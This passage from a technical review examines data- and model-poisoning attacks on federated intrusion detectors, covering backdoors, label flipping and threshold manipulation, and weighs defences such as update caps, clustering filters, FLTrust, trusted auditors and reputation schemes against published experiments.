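If a system can only abandon the round when it detects an invalid update, one malicious site can stop training by sending one every time. Bell and colleagues also designed a version, ACORN-robust, that removes cheating sites, but they did not benchmark it. Ma and colleagues estimated that ACORN-robust would take at least 203 to 341 seconds to combine updates from 1,000 sites, compared with 37 to 55 seconds for Armadillo. Most of the difference is waiting time, because ACORN-robust exchanges messages 9 to 13 times and Armadillo only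 three times.

These sizes are small for modern neural networks but large enough for some anomaly detectors. An autoencoder that compresses 100 features to 50 and then rebuilds them has about 10,000 parameters. For larger models, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed the updates before checking them. For an image model with 273,000 parameters, they compressed each update to 10,000 numbers, and accuracy fell by about 7 per cent.

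The number of sites also affects which system is practical. At the tested settings, Armadillo needs a committee of more than 255 members, so ten companies could not run it with those settings. EIFFeL may suit them better. Its traffic grows with the number of sites multiplied by the number of malicious sites it must withstand. If that pattern holds for small groups, the 132 MB in the table would fall to about 2.6 MB for ten sites, two of them malicious. EIFFeL's security theorem, as stated, covers at most two malicious sites in a group of ten.

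A group can save computing time by checking only some of the parameters. Lycklama and colleagues cut the proof time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9 by having the aggregator pick a random sample after the sites had committed to their updates. They assumed that an attacker must push at least 0.5 per cent of the parameters over the limit, in which case a sample of about 3,700 misses the attack once in 100 million tries. But if the attacker makes a huge change to a single parameter, the same sample catches it only about once in 70 tries. Bell and colleagues criticise another system's spot checks for this reason.

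Some systems instead divide each update between two or more servers, which check it together. This can be faster, but it protects privacy only if the servers don't all collude. Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that this arrangement is hard to set up in practice. It may be easier for a group of rival organisations, since two members that distrust each other could each run a server. Sites that share only counts or thresholds could also use a private statistics system that checks each input, such as the one Su, Bangalore and colleagues designed in *SCIF* (2025).

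### What a cap on updates achieves

Suppose an aggregator gives n updates equal weight and accepts none with a length above c. The most that f colluding sites can do is send updates of length c in the same direction. Compared with sending zeros, this shifts the average by

fc/n

in each round. If ten sites send changes to a shared threshold and the cap is 0.5, one liar can shift the threshold by 0.05 per round, and three can shift it by 0.15. Without a cap, the false report of 404 shifted it by 40 at once. If the aggregator weights updates by record count, the cap has to apply after weighting. Otherwise a site that claims 9,000 of 10,000 records can shift the average by 0.9c on its own.

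Over 100 rounds, one dishonest site could raise the threshold by 5 if the other sites did nothing to correct it, but normally they would. Suppose each honest site sends the difference between its own threshold and the shared one, capped at 0.5 in either direction. With the ten honest thresholds from the earlier example, the shared threshold settles at 5.25. If one of the sites at 4 sends +0.5 in every round instead, the shared threshold settles at 5.5, the same value as the median with one false report. The cap therefore provides some of the protection of a median, although the aggregator receives only the sum. It has a similar drawback, since the honest site at 14 loses most of its influence.

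The cap should be close to the length of honest updates, which usually shrink as training progresses. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median of the update lengths that sites report, because a minority of false reports has limited effect on a median.

Honest sites can correct the model only for behaviour that appears in their own records. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with backdoors in image classifiers, using one malicious site among the 30 or 40 in each round. Without a cap on update size, the site could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. When a cap prevented this, the site attacked in every round instead. A backdoor for common images succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, but one for rare images, such as European-style sevens, reached 50 per cent success after 75 rounds with digits and 500 with photographs. Traffic from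 new malware is similarly rare, since most honest sites have no examples of it.

### Correct calculations on false records

None of these checks can show that a site's records are true. Ma and colleagues' definition of security accepts that malicious sites can misreport their inputs within the allowed range. A site whose true threshold is 4 can commit to 20 and give a valid proof that the number lies between 0 and 20. A site can also feed invented records to an attested training program, and the attestation will still be genuine. In tests, Lycklama and colleagues planted backdoors for rare images using only false training data.

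Checks nearer the source of the data would prevent some fabrication. If every camera signed its own traffic records, a site could not invent records without a camera's key. But genuine records can also harm an intrusion detector. An infected camera would validly sign records of the malware traffic it sends, and a correct training program would then train the detector to treat that traffic as normal.

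## Experiments that poison shared intrusion detectors

False training records can pass every cryptographic check, so only experiments can show how much damage they do to a detector. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2009. In the most successful attacks, the poisoned detector accepts all of the attacker's traffic and still recognises normal traffic. Results vary widely, and most come from recorded traffic that researchers divided among simulated sites.

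### Slow poisoning of a backbone detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that looks for unusual traffic volumes on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that join smaller networks. One central program analyses the measurements from all the links, so this is not federated learning. The weakness is similar, though, because an attacker who can add traffic to a few links can change a model that covers the whole network.

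The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day, so a few directions describe most of the normal variation.

1. It measures the traffic on every link at regular intervals.
2. From past measurements, it finds the few directions of greatest variation and treats them as normal.
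3. It splits each new measurement into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder.
4. It raises an alarm if the remainder exceeds a threshold.

A flood of traffic aimed at one target affects only some links, so it leaves a large remainder. An attacker can hide a future flood by sending bursts of useless traffic over the same links while the detector collects its training data. The next model then treats more of the variation across those links as normal.

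Regular retraining lets the attacker do this gradually. Suppose a network has two links, A and B. Normal traffic has a variance of 9 along the direction where both links rise together and 1 along the direction where they move apart. The detector treats only the first direction as normal and raises an alarm if the part of a measurement outside it exceeds 3. Each week the attacker adds bursts small enough to avoid an alarm to link A in a fifth of the measurements, and the operator retrains the detector on that week's traffic.

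| Week | Size of each burst | Remainder from a flood of 6 on link A, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three weeks, the flood no longer raises an alarm. A burst of 5.6 would have raised one in the first week, but by the third week the model had shifted enough to accept it. The calculation ignores random noise and the rise in link A's average traffic.

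Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a defence that finds the normal directions more robustly. Ordinary PCA squares each measurement's distance from the average, so a few large bursts strongly affect the directions it finds. A robust method can instead use a measure of spread based on medians. In the example, four-fifths of the measurements contain no bursts, so this measure would change much less. The robust detector withstood poisoning far better than the original, but medians offer no protection once bursts appear in more than half of the measurements.

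### Infected devices behind honest gateways

DÏoT, the household detector described earlier, was designed on the assumption that no gateway is compromised. Some of the same researchers later showed, in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020), that an attacker can poison the detector through infected devices behind the gateways, without compromising any gateway.

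An infected device mixes a little malware traffic with its normal traffic, and a gateway that fails to detect the malware learns both as normal. DÏoT's alarm rule makes the malware easy to miss, because up to half of the packets in a window can look anomalous without raising an alarm. When the researchers added malware traffic to 7,688 windows from five types of device, the detector detected it only once there were, on average, about 37 malicious packets for every 100 harmless ones.

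The experiments used three sets of recordings:

- normal traffic from 18 devices in a smart home
- normal traffic from 28 devices in an office, recorded over 20 days
- attack traffic from five devices infected with Mirai, a well-known piece of malware that takes over household devices. It covers 13 types of activity, such as scanning for new victims and flooding a target with requests.

The two sets of normal traffic cover 46 devices. The researchers sorted these into 24 types and used a separate detector for each. They then divided each type's traffic among simulated gateways, about 3,000 packets to each.

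The main test used 100 gateways and traffic from one type of device, a Netatmo weather station. Twenty of the gateways each had an infected device behind them that sent 35 malicious packets for every 100 harmless ones. The resulting detector accepted all the malicious traffic and still classified all the normal traffic correctly. The researchers report that the attack succeeded completely at every share of affected gateways they tested above 5 per cent.

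The other 80 gateways could not prevent this, probably because their records contained no malware traffic, so training on them did little to make the model reject it. The same weakness allowed backdoors for rare images to survive a cap on update size.

A rate of 35 per cent is close to the average at which the detector reacts, so some gateways might have noticed the traffic and left it out of their training data. But with 25 gateways affected, a lower rate of 20 per cent was also enough, even when the aggregator used clustering to discard unusual updates, or clipped large updates and added noise.

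Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, points out that Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed number of gateways, so their results don't show how the attack scales. He varied the group from 10 to 500 sites, with up to 200 of them malicious. He also varied the trigger, which is the set of traffic features that activates the backdoor. A trigger has to occur in real network traffic to be useful to an attacker, a restriction that experiments on photographs don't face. Group size, the number of malicious sites, and the choice and number of trigger features could each determine whether the attack succeeded.

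### What accuracy leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues reported separate results for malicious and normal traffic. Many other studies report only accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly. When attacks are rare, accuracy barely changes even if the detector misses most of them.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. The table shows its results before and after an attacker poisons it.

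| Events | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, before poisoning | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 normal events, before poisoning | 50 | 9,850 |
| 100 attacks, after poisoning | 15 | 85 |
| 9,900 normal events, after poisoning | 50 | 9,850 |

Poisoning raises the missed-attack rate from 5 to 85 per cent but lowers accuracy only from 99.45 to 98.65 per cent. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99 per cent.

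If p is the share of events that are attacks, m the missed-attack rate and q the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = 1 − pm − (1 − p)q.

A rise in m therefore lowers accuracy by only p times that rise. In the card-fraud data mentioned earlier, p is about 0.0017, so a detector that went from catching every fraud to missing every one would lose only about 0.17 percentage points of accuracy.

A backdoor can be hard to see even in the missed-attack rate. If the 100 attacks consist of 20 types with five examples each, and the attacker makes the model miss every attack of one type, the overall missed-attack rate rises only from 5 to about 10 per cent. A group needs a separate rate for each type of attack, but it can calculate one only for types it already has examples of.

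An experiment with photographs shows the same effect. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier at 50 sites, some of which had labelled their pictures of dogs as cats. Without poisoning, the model recognised 69.2 per cent of dogs. This fell to about 61 per cent when a tenth of the sites were malicious, 19.7 per cent with three-tenths, and zero with four-tenths. In the last case, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. Dogs made up a tenth of the pictures, so failing to recognise any of them would by itself have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. It fell by only 3.9 points, presumably because the model became better at recognising cats.

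### False labels in collaborative intrusion detection

Some shared intrusion detectors learn from records labelled as normal or as attacks, rather than from normal behaviour alone. A site can poison such a detector by changing labels, which researchers call label flipping. The detector learns to miss attacks if the site labels them as normal, and to raise false alarms if the site labels normal traffic as an attack.

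Earlier work had largely overlooked label-flipping attacks on federated intrusion detection, so Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) studied them systematically in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*. They found that label flipping can do significant harm, especially when it targets a particular class of traffic, but that the effect depends on the attack's parameters and the data set.

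*Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that the effect of label flipping ranged from severe to very slight, depending on the data and training settings. It also found that protecting the detector is difficult when sites have different data. A single experiment, whether the attack in it proves devastating or harmless, is therefore weak evidence of how a detector trained on other traffic with other settings would fare.

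The kind of false data matters too. In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) poisoned one site out of ten using two collections of network traffic. Flipping labels at random had almost no effect on the shared model's accuracy. Altering the records' features did more harm, although accuracy stayed high.

*BRFID* (2026) describes a test with a different type of model, a forest of decision trees. Three sites each train 100 trees, and the shared detector combines all 300. One site labels attacks as normal, so a third of the trees learn to treat attacks as harmless.

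By a rough calculation, if the forest decides by majority vote, the malicious site raises the share of honest trees that must recognise an attack from just over half to about three-quarters. Without that site, an alarm needs votes from at least 101 of the 200 honest trees. When the site adds 100 trees that always vote "normal", an alarm needs 151 of 300 votes, all of them from honest trees. Obvious attacks would still raise an alarm, but the detector would miss those that only one of the honest sites had learned to recognise.

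Label flipping can also cause false alarms. In a preliminary test with one central data set, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) relabelled 60 per cent of the normal records as attacks (*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*). Three types of neural network that had recognised all the normal traffic before the change recognised none of it afterwards. Only 8 per cent of the alarms for one type of flood attack were then genuine.

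### Random and coordinated attackers

Several malicious sites do more harm if they all push the model in the same direction. Suppose f of n sites each add a false change of length a to their updates, and the aggregator takes a plain average. If the changes all point the same way, they move the average by fa/n. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel out and typically move it by only

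√f × a/n.

With 20 malicious sites out of 100, these come to 0.2a and about 0.045a, so coordination makes the attack about 4.5 times as strong.

The sites don't have to communicate for this to happen. In the DÏoT experiment, all 20 affected gateways learned Mirai's traffic, so their updates pushed the model in a similar direction even though the gateways did not communicate. A widespread infection can therefore have the effect of a coordinated attack. Independent labelling mistakes at different sites are closer to the random case, which may be why random errors do relatively little damage.

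Experiments have mostly tested the related question of how much an attacker gains by planning what to corrupt. *Adapt-LFA* presents an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which labels to flip, so that each false label causes as many errors as possible. Ferrag and colleagues compared several ways of assigning false labels and found that swapping labels between classes did more harm than alternatives such as shuffling them. They also found that the attack was more severe when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and took over the sites that contributed most to it.

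These results suggest that tests with random errors underestimate the damage a deliberate attacker can do. But the experiments vary the attacker's knowledge rather than the coordination between sites. Measuring the effect of coordination would require corrupting the same number of sites to the same degree, once with a common target and once with independent targets.

### Early and late poisoning

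Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model could still reach good accuracy if the poisoning ended early in training, because later updates from honest sites repaired the damage. They concluded that malicious sites do the most harm if they take part in the late rounds and are available often. Availability mattered because the aggregator chose only five of the 50 sites in each round.

Ferrag and colleagues' results show how much a detector's accuracy can depend on the last round of training. They trained a detector to tell apart normal traffic and 14 types of attack, with ten sites contributing to each update. The table gives its accuracy after rounds 9 and 10, the last two.

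| Data at the sites | Malicious sites | Accuracy after round 9 | Accuracy after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0 | 94.91% | 94.93% |
| Similar | 3 | 20.91% | 94.33% |
| Similar | 7 | 7.55% | 85.98% |
| Different | 0 | 94.17% | 94.18% |
| Different | 3 | 93.70% | 94.00% |
| Different | 7 | 93.99% | 30.04% |

The paper's summary highlights a fall in accuracy from 94.18 to 30.04 per cent when sites have different data. That result required seven malicious sites out of ten, more than any combining rule can tolerate, and accuracy had been 93.99 per cent one round earlier. With three malicious sites and similar data, the final accuracy looked almost normal, but a group that had stopped training after nine rounds would have had a useless detector. Poisoning made training unstable in several of these tests, which the last round's accuracy alone does not show.

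Operators often keep retraining intrusion detectors as traffic changes, so training has no final round. An attacker who needs a backdoor to survive until the real attack must therefore keep poisoning the model or poison it shortly beforehand. *Federated Learning and Network Security* (Busnel and Lavaur, 2025) distinguishes attacks in a single round from attacks over many rounds, in which a site can slowly increase the share of false data. This gradual attack resembles the backbone example because each new model makes the next increase look less unusual.

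### Poisoning the alarm threshold

A shared detector with a sound model can still miss attacks if its alarm threshold is wrong. Groups often calculate the threshold separately from the model, so a robust rule for combining model updates does not protect the threshold.

Suppose ten sites have equal numbers of records and each sends the mean and variance of its anomaly scores, as in Laridi and colleagues' scheme. The group sets the threshold three standard deviations above the overall mean. If every site reports a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the threshold is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.

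Now one site reports the same mean but a variance of 91. The overall variance becomes (9 × 1 + 91)/10 = 10, and the standard deviation about 3.16, so the threshold rises to about 10.5. An attack that scores 6 no longer raises an alarm at any site. The aggregator would find nothing wrong with the site's mean or its model update. It would also have to check the variance, and an honest site with unusually varied traffic might fail that check.

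Lowering this threshold is harder. If the site reports a variance of zero, the overall variance falls only to 0.9 and the threshold to about 3.85. The site could lower the threshold further by also reporting a false mean, but that would be easier to notice.

A percentile is less sensitive to one extreme value, but a site can still move it by contributing many records. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes such an attack on a detector of unusual program launches. The detector gives rare events low scores and raises an alarm when a score is below a threshold. A malicious site adds many rare events unrelated to its planned attack. These fill the low end of the score distribution and pull the threshold down, so the planned attack no longer raises an alarm.

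For example, suppose the group has 1,000 recorded events and raises an alarm for the rarest 1 per cent, which is ten events. An attack ranked eighth rarest is caught. If the malicious site adds 300 even rarer events, the rarest 1 per cent becomes 13 events, all of them invented. The attack now ranks about 308th and goes unnoticed. The site's contribution doesn't need to include the attack, so searching it for records that resemble known attacks would find nothing.

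Limiting how many records each site may contribute would reduce this problem. The group could also calculate a threshold at each site and take the median, although, as already described, the median has drawbacks when honest sites differ.

### How realistic the experiments are

Much of the traffic in these experiments is old. *BRFID*, published in September 2026, uses CICIDS2017, a public data set released in 2017, and calls it the standard modern data set. Experiments on old traffic can still show that an attack is possible, but normal traffic and malware have changed, so the exact success rates may not apply today.

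Some test data also make detection too easy. On data from a purpose-built testbed, Ferrag and colleagues' detector only had to separate attacks from normal traffic. It was 100 per cent accurate both without poisoning and after ten rounds with seven of the ten sites malicious. A detector can get much worse and still recognise attacks that differ so clearly from normal traffic, so the test may understate what poisoning would do to a detector that has to recognise subtle attacks.

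Attacks are also far more common in many test sets than on real networks. *BRFID* ensures that attacks make up at least 10 per cent of each site's traffic, so that every site can learn what they look like. A real organisation may have few confirmed examples or none. A single malicious site could then supply most of the group's records of a particular attack, and honest sites would have few correctly labelled examples to counter its false labels.

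Researchers usually create the sites by dividing one data set. In the DÏoT study, honest gateways therefore differed much less than real homes would. *BRFID* sends 60 per cent of each attack type to one main site and shares out the rest, so the sites differ only in their mix of attacks. According to Busnel and Lavaur, organisations also differ in the traffic they monitor, the security products they use and sometimes the design of their models. Sites with different model designs cannot average their parameters, so most of these experiments don't apply to them.

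*Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2024) reports poisoning tests on small physical computers (Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson boards), in which the shared detector remained vulnerable. Such a testbed can reveal delays and hardware limits that a simulation misses, but not how traffic differs between real organisations or how often their devices become infected.

Most of the studies also fix the share of malicious sites before training starts, at levels from a few per cent to 70 per cent. Researchers choose these levels to find out when an attack works and do not base them on observed outbreaks. In a real outbreak, the share would change from week to week as malware spread and owners cleaned their devices. It could stay below one gateway in a thousand, or reach most of the homes that own a particular camera within days. Each detector in DÏoT covers a single type of device, so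 most of the gateways training that camera's detector would then be sending poisoned updates.

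## Experiments that test defences

An aggregator can judge an update by comparing it with the other updates, checking it against trusted records, or asking other sites to test it. A site can also clean its own records before training. Researchers report good results for several of these defences, but few of their tests include an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

### Filtering out unusual updates

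Update filtering works only if poisoned updates look different from honest ones. In a 2020 study of household detectors, Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple filter representative of several published ones.

1. The aggregator measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. A clustering program uses the distances to divide the updates into two groups.
3. The aggregator discards the smaller group and averages the larger one.

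The test used 100 gateways, 25 of which had an infected device behind them. When the infected devices sent 30 malicious packets for every 100 harmless ones, the filter removed the poisoned updates. At 20 per 100, the filter missed the poisoned updates, and after three rounds the detector accepted all the malicious traffic. The weaker poisoning had changed the updates too little for the filter to distinguish them from clean ones.

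An attacker can therefore defeat this filter by sending less malware traffic. The filter also has a drawback when nobody attacks, because it always forms two groups and discards one.

The same study tested a defence that limits every update instead of looking for bad ones. The aggregator shrinks any update longer than 2, a limit based on the lengths of honest updates, and adds random noise to the combined model. At the highest noise level, the detector's accuracy on normal traffic fell to 94.2 per cent. The attack still succeeded completely after four rounds if the infected devices sent at least 20 malicious packets per 100. The limit probably had little effect because the poisoned updates were not unusually long. Random noise also tends to cancel out over several rounds, while the poisoned updates keep shifting the model in the same direction.

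Alkazaz (2026), in *FedSecure*, describes a filter that doesn't force the updates into two groups.

1. A clustering method called DBSCAN links updates that lie within a set distance of each other. Linked updates form clusters, and an update with no close neighbour is an outlier.
2. The aggregator keeps the main cluster and discards everything else.
3. It finds the geometric median of the updates it kept.
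4. It averages them, giving more weight to those that point in nearly the same direction as the median.

At the tested setting, an update that points the same way as the median gets about 7.4 times the weight of one at right angles to the median. The weights don't depend on record counts, so a site can't increase its weight by overstating its count.

The earlier example of ten thresholds shows how such a filter can fail. Suppose the aggregator links thresholds that differ by at most 1 and takes a plain average of the main cluster. The honest reports are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 14. The first nine form a cluster with a mean of 5.1, so the filter discards the 14 even though it is honest.

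A false report of 404 would also be an outlier. But a malicious site that knows the linking distance can report 7, which links to the reports of 6 and stays in the cluster. Several malicious sites can build a chain of false reports. If both sites at 4 and one site at 5 report 7, 8 and 9 instead, the filter keeps all three false reports and the mean rises to 6.3.

FLAME and DeepSight are better-known filters that also look for groups of similar updates.

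### What an F1 score measures

Alkazaz reports most results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, the detector raised 145 alarms before poisoning, 95 of them genuine, and missed 5 attacks. Its precision was 66 per cent and its recall 95 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.78. After poisoning, it caught only 15 of the 100 attacks and F1 fell to 0.18, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

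F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If half of the events were attacks, the unpoisoned detector would have an F1 of 0.97 instead of 0.78, with the same missed-attack and false-alarm rates. On that data, a detector that raised an alarm for every event would score 0.67, so a useless detector can get a middling F1.

### FedSecure with 40 per cent of sites malicious

Alkazaz divided recorded traffic from a testbed of 105 devices among 100 simulated sites. Each of the 200 rounds used ten sites chosen at random. The malicious sites flipped the labels of half their records at random. Under severe label skew, a few sites held most of the records of each type of traffic.

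The table compares FedSecure with Krum and with FedProx, a version of federated averaging that penalises large differences between each site's model and the shared model during training.

| Label skew | Malicious sites | F1, FedProx | F1, Krum | F1, FedSecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mild | 40% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Severe | 0% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Severe | 40% | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

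FedProx has no defence against poisoning, so its low score in the last row is unsurprising. Krum is a fairer comparison, but under severe skew it already trailed FedSecure by 0.20 without an attack, and the attack widened the gap to 0.27. Most of FedSecure's advantage over Krum in the last row therefore comes from how it handles differences between sites.

Another test evaluated the two parts of the defence separately, with 30 per cent of sites malicious and severe skew. The weighting alone gave an F1 of 0.51, the filter alone gave 0.68, and both together gave 0.75. Without an attack, adding the filter lowered F1 by less than 0.01.

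FedSecure also made a backdoor less effective. When 30 per cent of sites were malicious and skew was moderate, the detector trained with plain averaging accepted 91 per cent of the records containing the attacker's trigger, while the one trained with FedSecure accepted 12 per cent.

The share of malicious sites varied between rounds because the aggregator chose sites at random. With 40 malicious sites among 100, malicious sites outnumber honest ones in about 15 per cent of rounds, or roughly 31 of 200. Alkazaz acknowledges that poisoned updates could then form the main cluster, in which case the filter would keep them and discard the honest ones. Malicious sites with a shared target might well produce such a cluster, but random false labels are unlikely to because they push the model in different directions.

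Several details make the exact figures uncertain:

- The paper describes the results as averages over five runs, but also lists an evaluation over several runs as future work.
- Krum reportedly reached an F1 of 0.80 under severe skew with 30 per cent of sites malicious, although it scored only 0.64 under the same skew without an attack.
- FedSecure reportedly reached 0.80 in that attack too, but the test of its two parts gives 0.75 for the same conditions.

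Alkazaz also reports a detection rate above 90 per cent with 30 per cent of sites malicious and highly varied data. If that figure and the F1 of 0.75 describe the same results, precision was at most about 65 per cent, so at least one alarm in three was false. This estimate is approximate because the detector distinguishes 34 classes of traffic and the paper does not explain how it combines their scores.

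### Tolerating half or more of the sites

As shown earlier, an aggregator that receives only the sites' updates cannot produce a reliable model when half of the sites are malicious. To tolerate that many, it also needs information that the malicious sites do not control.

FLTrust scores updates using a small, clean set of trusted records that the aggregator holds. Alkazaz describes this defence but did not test it.

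1. The aggregator trains the current model on its trusted records, which gives a reference update.
2. It compares the direction of each site's update with that of the reference. The score is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
3. It gives no weight to updates with a score of zero or below, and scales the others to the length of the reference.
4. It averages those updates, weighted by their scores.

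Suppose a model has two parameters. The first affects how it scores web traffic, and the second affects how it scores a rare protocol that is missing from the trusted records. The reference update is (2, 0). Four honest sites send (1.6, 1.2) and six malicious sites send (−40, 0). The malicious updates point away from the reference, so they get no weight. The combined update is (1.6, 1.2), the same update the honest sites sent, even though most of the sites are malicious.

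If the six sites sent (1.6, −1.2) instead, all ten updates would score 0.8 and the combined update would be (1.6, −0.24). The trusted records would still protect the first parameter, but the malicious majority would control the second. In an intrusion detector, the second parameter could represent new malware missing from the trusted records.

FLTrust requires the aggregator to have trusted records, and Alkazaz left it out of the comparison because no suitable data were available. A group could use one member's records, but updates that match that member's network would then score better than updates from an honest site with unusual traffic.

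### A trusted auditor

Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, rely on a trusted auditor that checks every update before the aggregator uses it.

1. The auditor sorts updates into clusters. It carries over part of the previous round's result, so that one unusual round does not change the clusters much.
2. It measures each update's distance from the centre of its cluster, relative to how much updates normally vary in that direction. A difference of 5 therefore counts for more where updates usually vary by 1 than where they vary by 10.
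3. It compares this distance with the same site's distance in the previous round.
4. It applies limits to the update's length, its distance and the change in distance. It accepts updates within all the limits, gives less weight to moderate violations and rejects large ones.

The test used 20 simulated sites and traffic from nine household devices infected with malware. The table gives the results when half of the sites were malicious.

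| Data at the sites | Attack | No defence: accuracy | No defence: F1 | SecureDyn-FL: accuracy | SecureDyn-FL: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Targeted | 94.0% | 0.04 | 99.2% | 0.89 |
| Different | Untargeted | 76.1% | 0.62 | 96.7% | 0.84 |
| Similar | Targeted | 60.0% | 0.47 | 99.5% | 0.98 |
| Similar | Untargeted | 52.0% | 0.55 | 99.1% | 0.96 |

The paper's headline F1 of 0.989 comes from a different set of tests, in which Soomro and colleagues say most sites were honest. Attacks also made up nearly half of the data set, which makes a high F1 easier to reach than on a real network.

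The auditor gets its outside information from training. Soomro and colleagues describe training it on updates already labelled as honest or malicious, although they say elsewhere that it needs no labelled attack examples. A real group would probably have to simulate attacks to get such labels, and an auditor trained on simulated attacks might miss other kinds. The auditor also registers the sites and distributes their encryption keys, so every site has to trust it.

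The same researchers tested FLTrust and other defences on intrusion data to compare them with their own system, SecureDyn-FL. In one set of tests, half of the sites had only normal traffic and the other half had only attacks. When malicious sites labelled normal traffic as attacks, FLTrust's accuracy fell to 46 per cent and its F1 to 0.64, almost the same scores as a detector that raised an alarm for every record in that test. The trimmed mean failed in the same way, while plain averaging stayed 98.6 per cent accurate and beat SecureDyn-FL, which was 96.0 per cent accurate. Peng and colleagues had earlier reported a similar finding, that a plain mean can beat robust rules when labels are false and sites differ widely.

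FLTrust did much better when all the malicious sites sent the same poisoned update. The attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time against FLTrust, compared with 4 per cent against SecureDyn-FL. But FLTrust failed again when malicious sites enlarged their updates, which is surprising because it scales updates to a common length. The result may reflect how the researchers implemented FLTrust.

Soomro and colleagues also compare SecureDyn-FL with four other shared intrusion detectors. They drew artificial training curves for those four from the final accuracies in the original papers, rather than running the detectors again.

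### Cross-testing and reputation

Organisations can also test one another's models. In *Metrics and Strategies for Adversarial Mitigation in Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection*, Lavaur, Busnel and colleagues (2023) note that differences between sites make it hard to reach a suitable shared model. In 2024, four of the same researchers presented RADAR, which the bibliography dblp lists as a system for assessing model quality in "reputation-aware" federated learning.

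A scheme that combines cross-testing with reputation can work like this.

1. Each site trains a model and sends it to the others.
2. Every site tests the models it receives on its own records and reports a score for each.
3. The aggregator takes the median of each model's scores.
4. It combines the result with the site's past scores to give a reputation, and gives sites with a better reputation more weight in the average.

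If ten companies each test the other nine companies' models, that takes 90 tests per round, which is practical for small models. Each model gets nine scores, so the median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as no more than four testers are dishonest.

The median is less useful against a backdoor. If only one company has records of the malware that the backdoor protects, that company gives the poisoned model a low score, but the other eight give it high scores and the median stays high. If the aggregator used the lowest score instead, any malicious tester could block an honest company's model by giving it a zero.

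Another problem is that a good model of one organisation's network may score badly on another's. The aggregator could group similar sites and train a model for each group. But a group of three can tolerate only one malicious site, so two colluding sites that pose as similar to an honest one could control the group's model.

Cross-testing also requires sites to show their models to rivals, who might reconstruct training data from them.

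Reputation adds memory, which helps against a site that attacks repeatedly. It also gives a patient attacker something to exploit. Suppose the aggregator calculates

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × latest score,

where a good update scores 1 and a bad one 0. It excludes any site whose reputation falls below 0.5. A site with a perfect record can send six bad updates in a row before the seventh takes it below the limit. If it attacks only in every third round, its reputation never falls below about 0.63, so it can continue indefinitely. This assumes that the aggregator recognises every bad update, which a careful attacker would try to prevent.

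*RepuNet* (2025) is a reputation system for sites that exchange models directly, without an aggregator. Each site scores its neighbours on how similar their models are to its own, how much their parameters have changed, how late their messages arrive and how many they send. The last two measures can expose a site that tries to slow or flood the network, but not one that sends a poisoned model on time in a single message.

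In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) argue that defences that use fixed thresholds and classify sites simply as honest or malicious cannot adapt to sites whose behaviour changes. They propose giving each site a reputation that adapts over time. An adaptive threshold may adjust to an honest site whose network is changing, but a malicious site can try to shift the threshold by changing its updates slowly.

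### Cleaning records at the site

If an infected device is behind an honest gateway, the gateway can try to remove the malware traffic before training. The household detector already does this to some extent.

1. The gateway checks new traffic with the current model.
2. It leaves out any traffic that raises an alarm.
3. It trains on the rest.

Small amounts of malware traffic can pass this check. Nguyen and colleagues suggested making the detector more sensitive to such small amounts, or using training methods designed for noisy data and outliers, but tested neither.

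A gateway could use a stricter limit for training than for alarms. Leaving some harmless packets out of the training data matters little, whereas a false alarm takes up someone's time. But the model may then never learn legitimate new behaviour. If a software update changes how a camera communicates, a strict filter would remove the new traffic each time, and the detector would keep classifying it as suspicious.

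The check also needs a sound starting model. If the current model already accepts the malware, the filter will keep the malware's traffic. A malicious site can turn the filter off unless attested hardware forces the site to run the agreed program.

### Attackers who adapt

A test against a fixed attack shows how a defence performs against an attacker who does not adapt to it. A real attacker might know the combining rule, especially if he belongs to the group that chose it. He also receives the shared model every round and can use his own honest records to estimate what other sites will send.

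An attacker can use this knowledge to hide within the normal variation among honest sites. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, each honest update typically differs from the honest average by 0.01 in each parameter, so its distance from that average is about 10. If the differences are random, two honest updates are about 14 apart.

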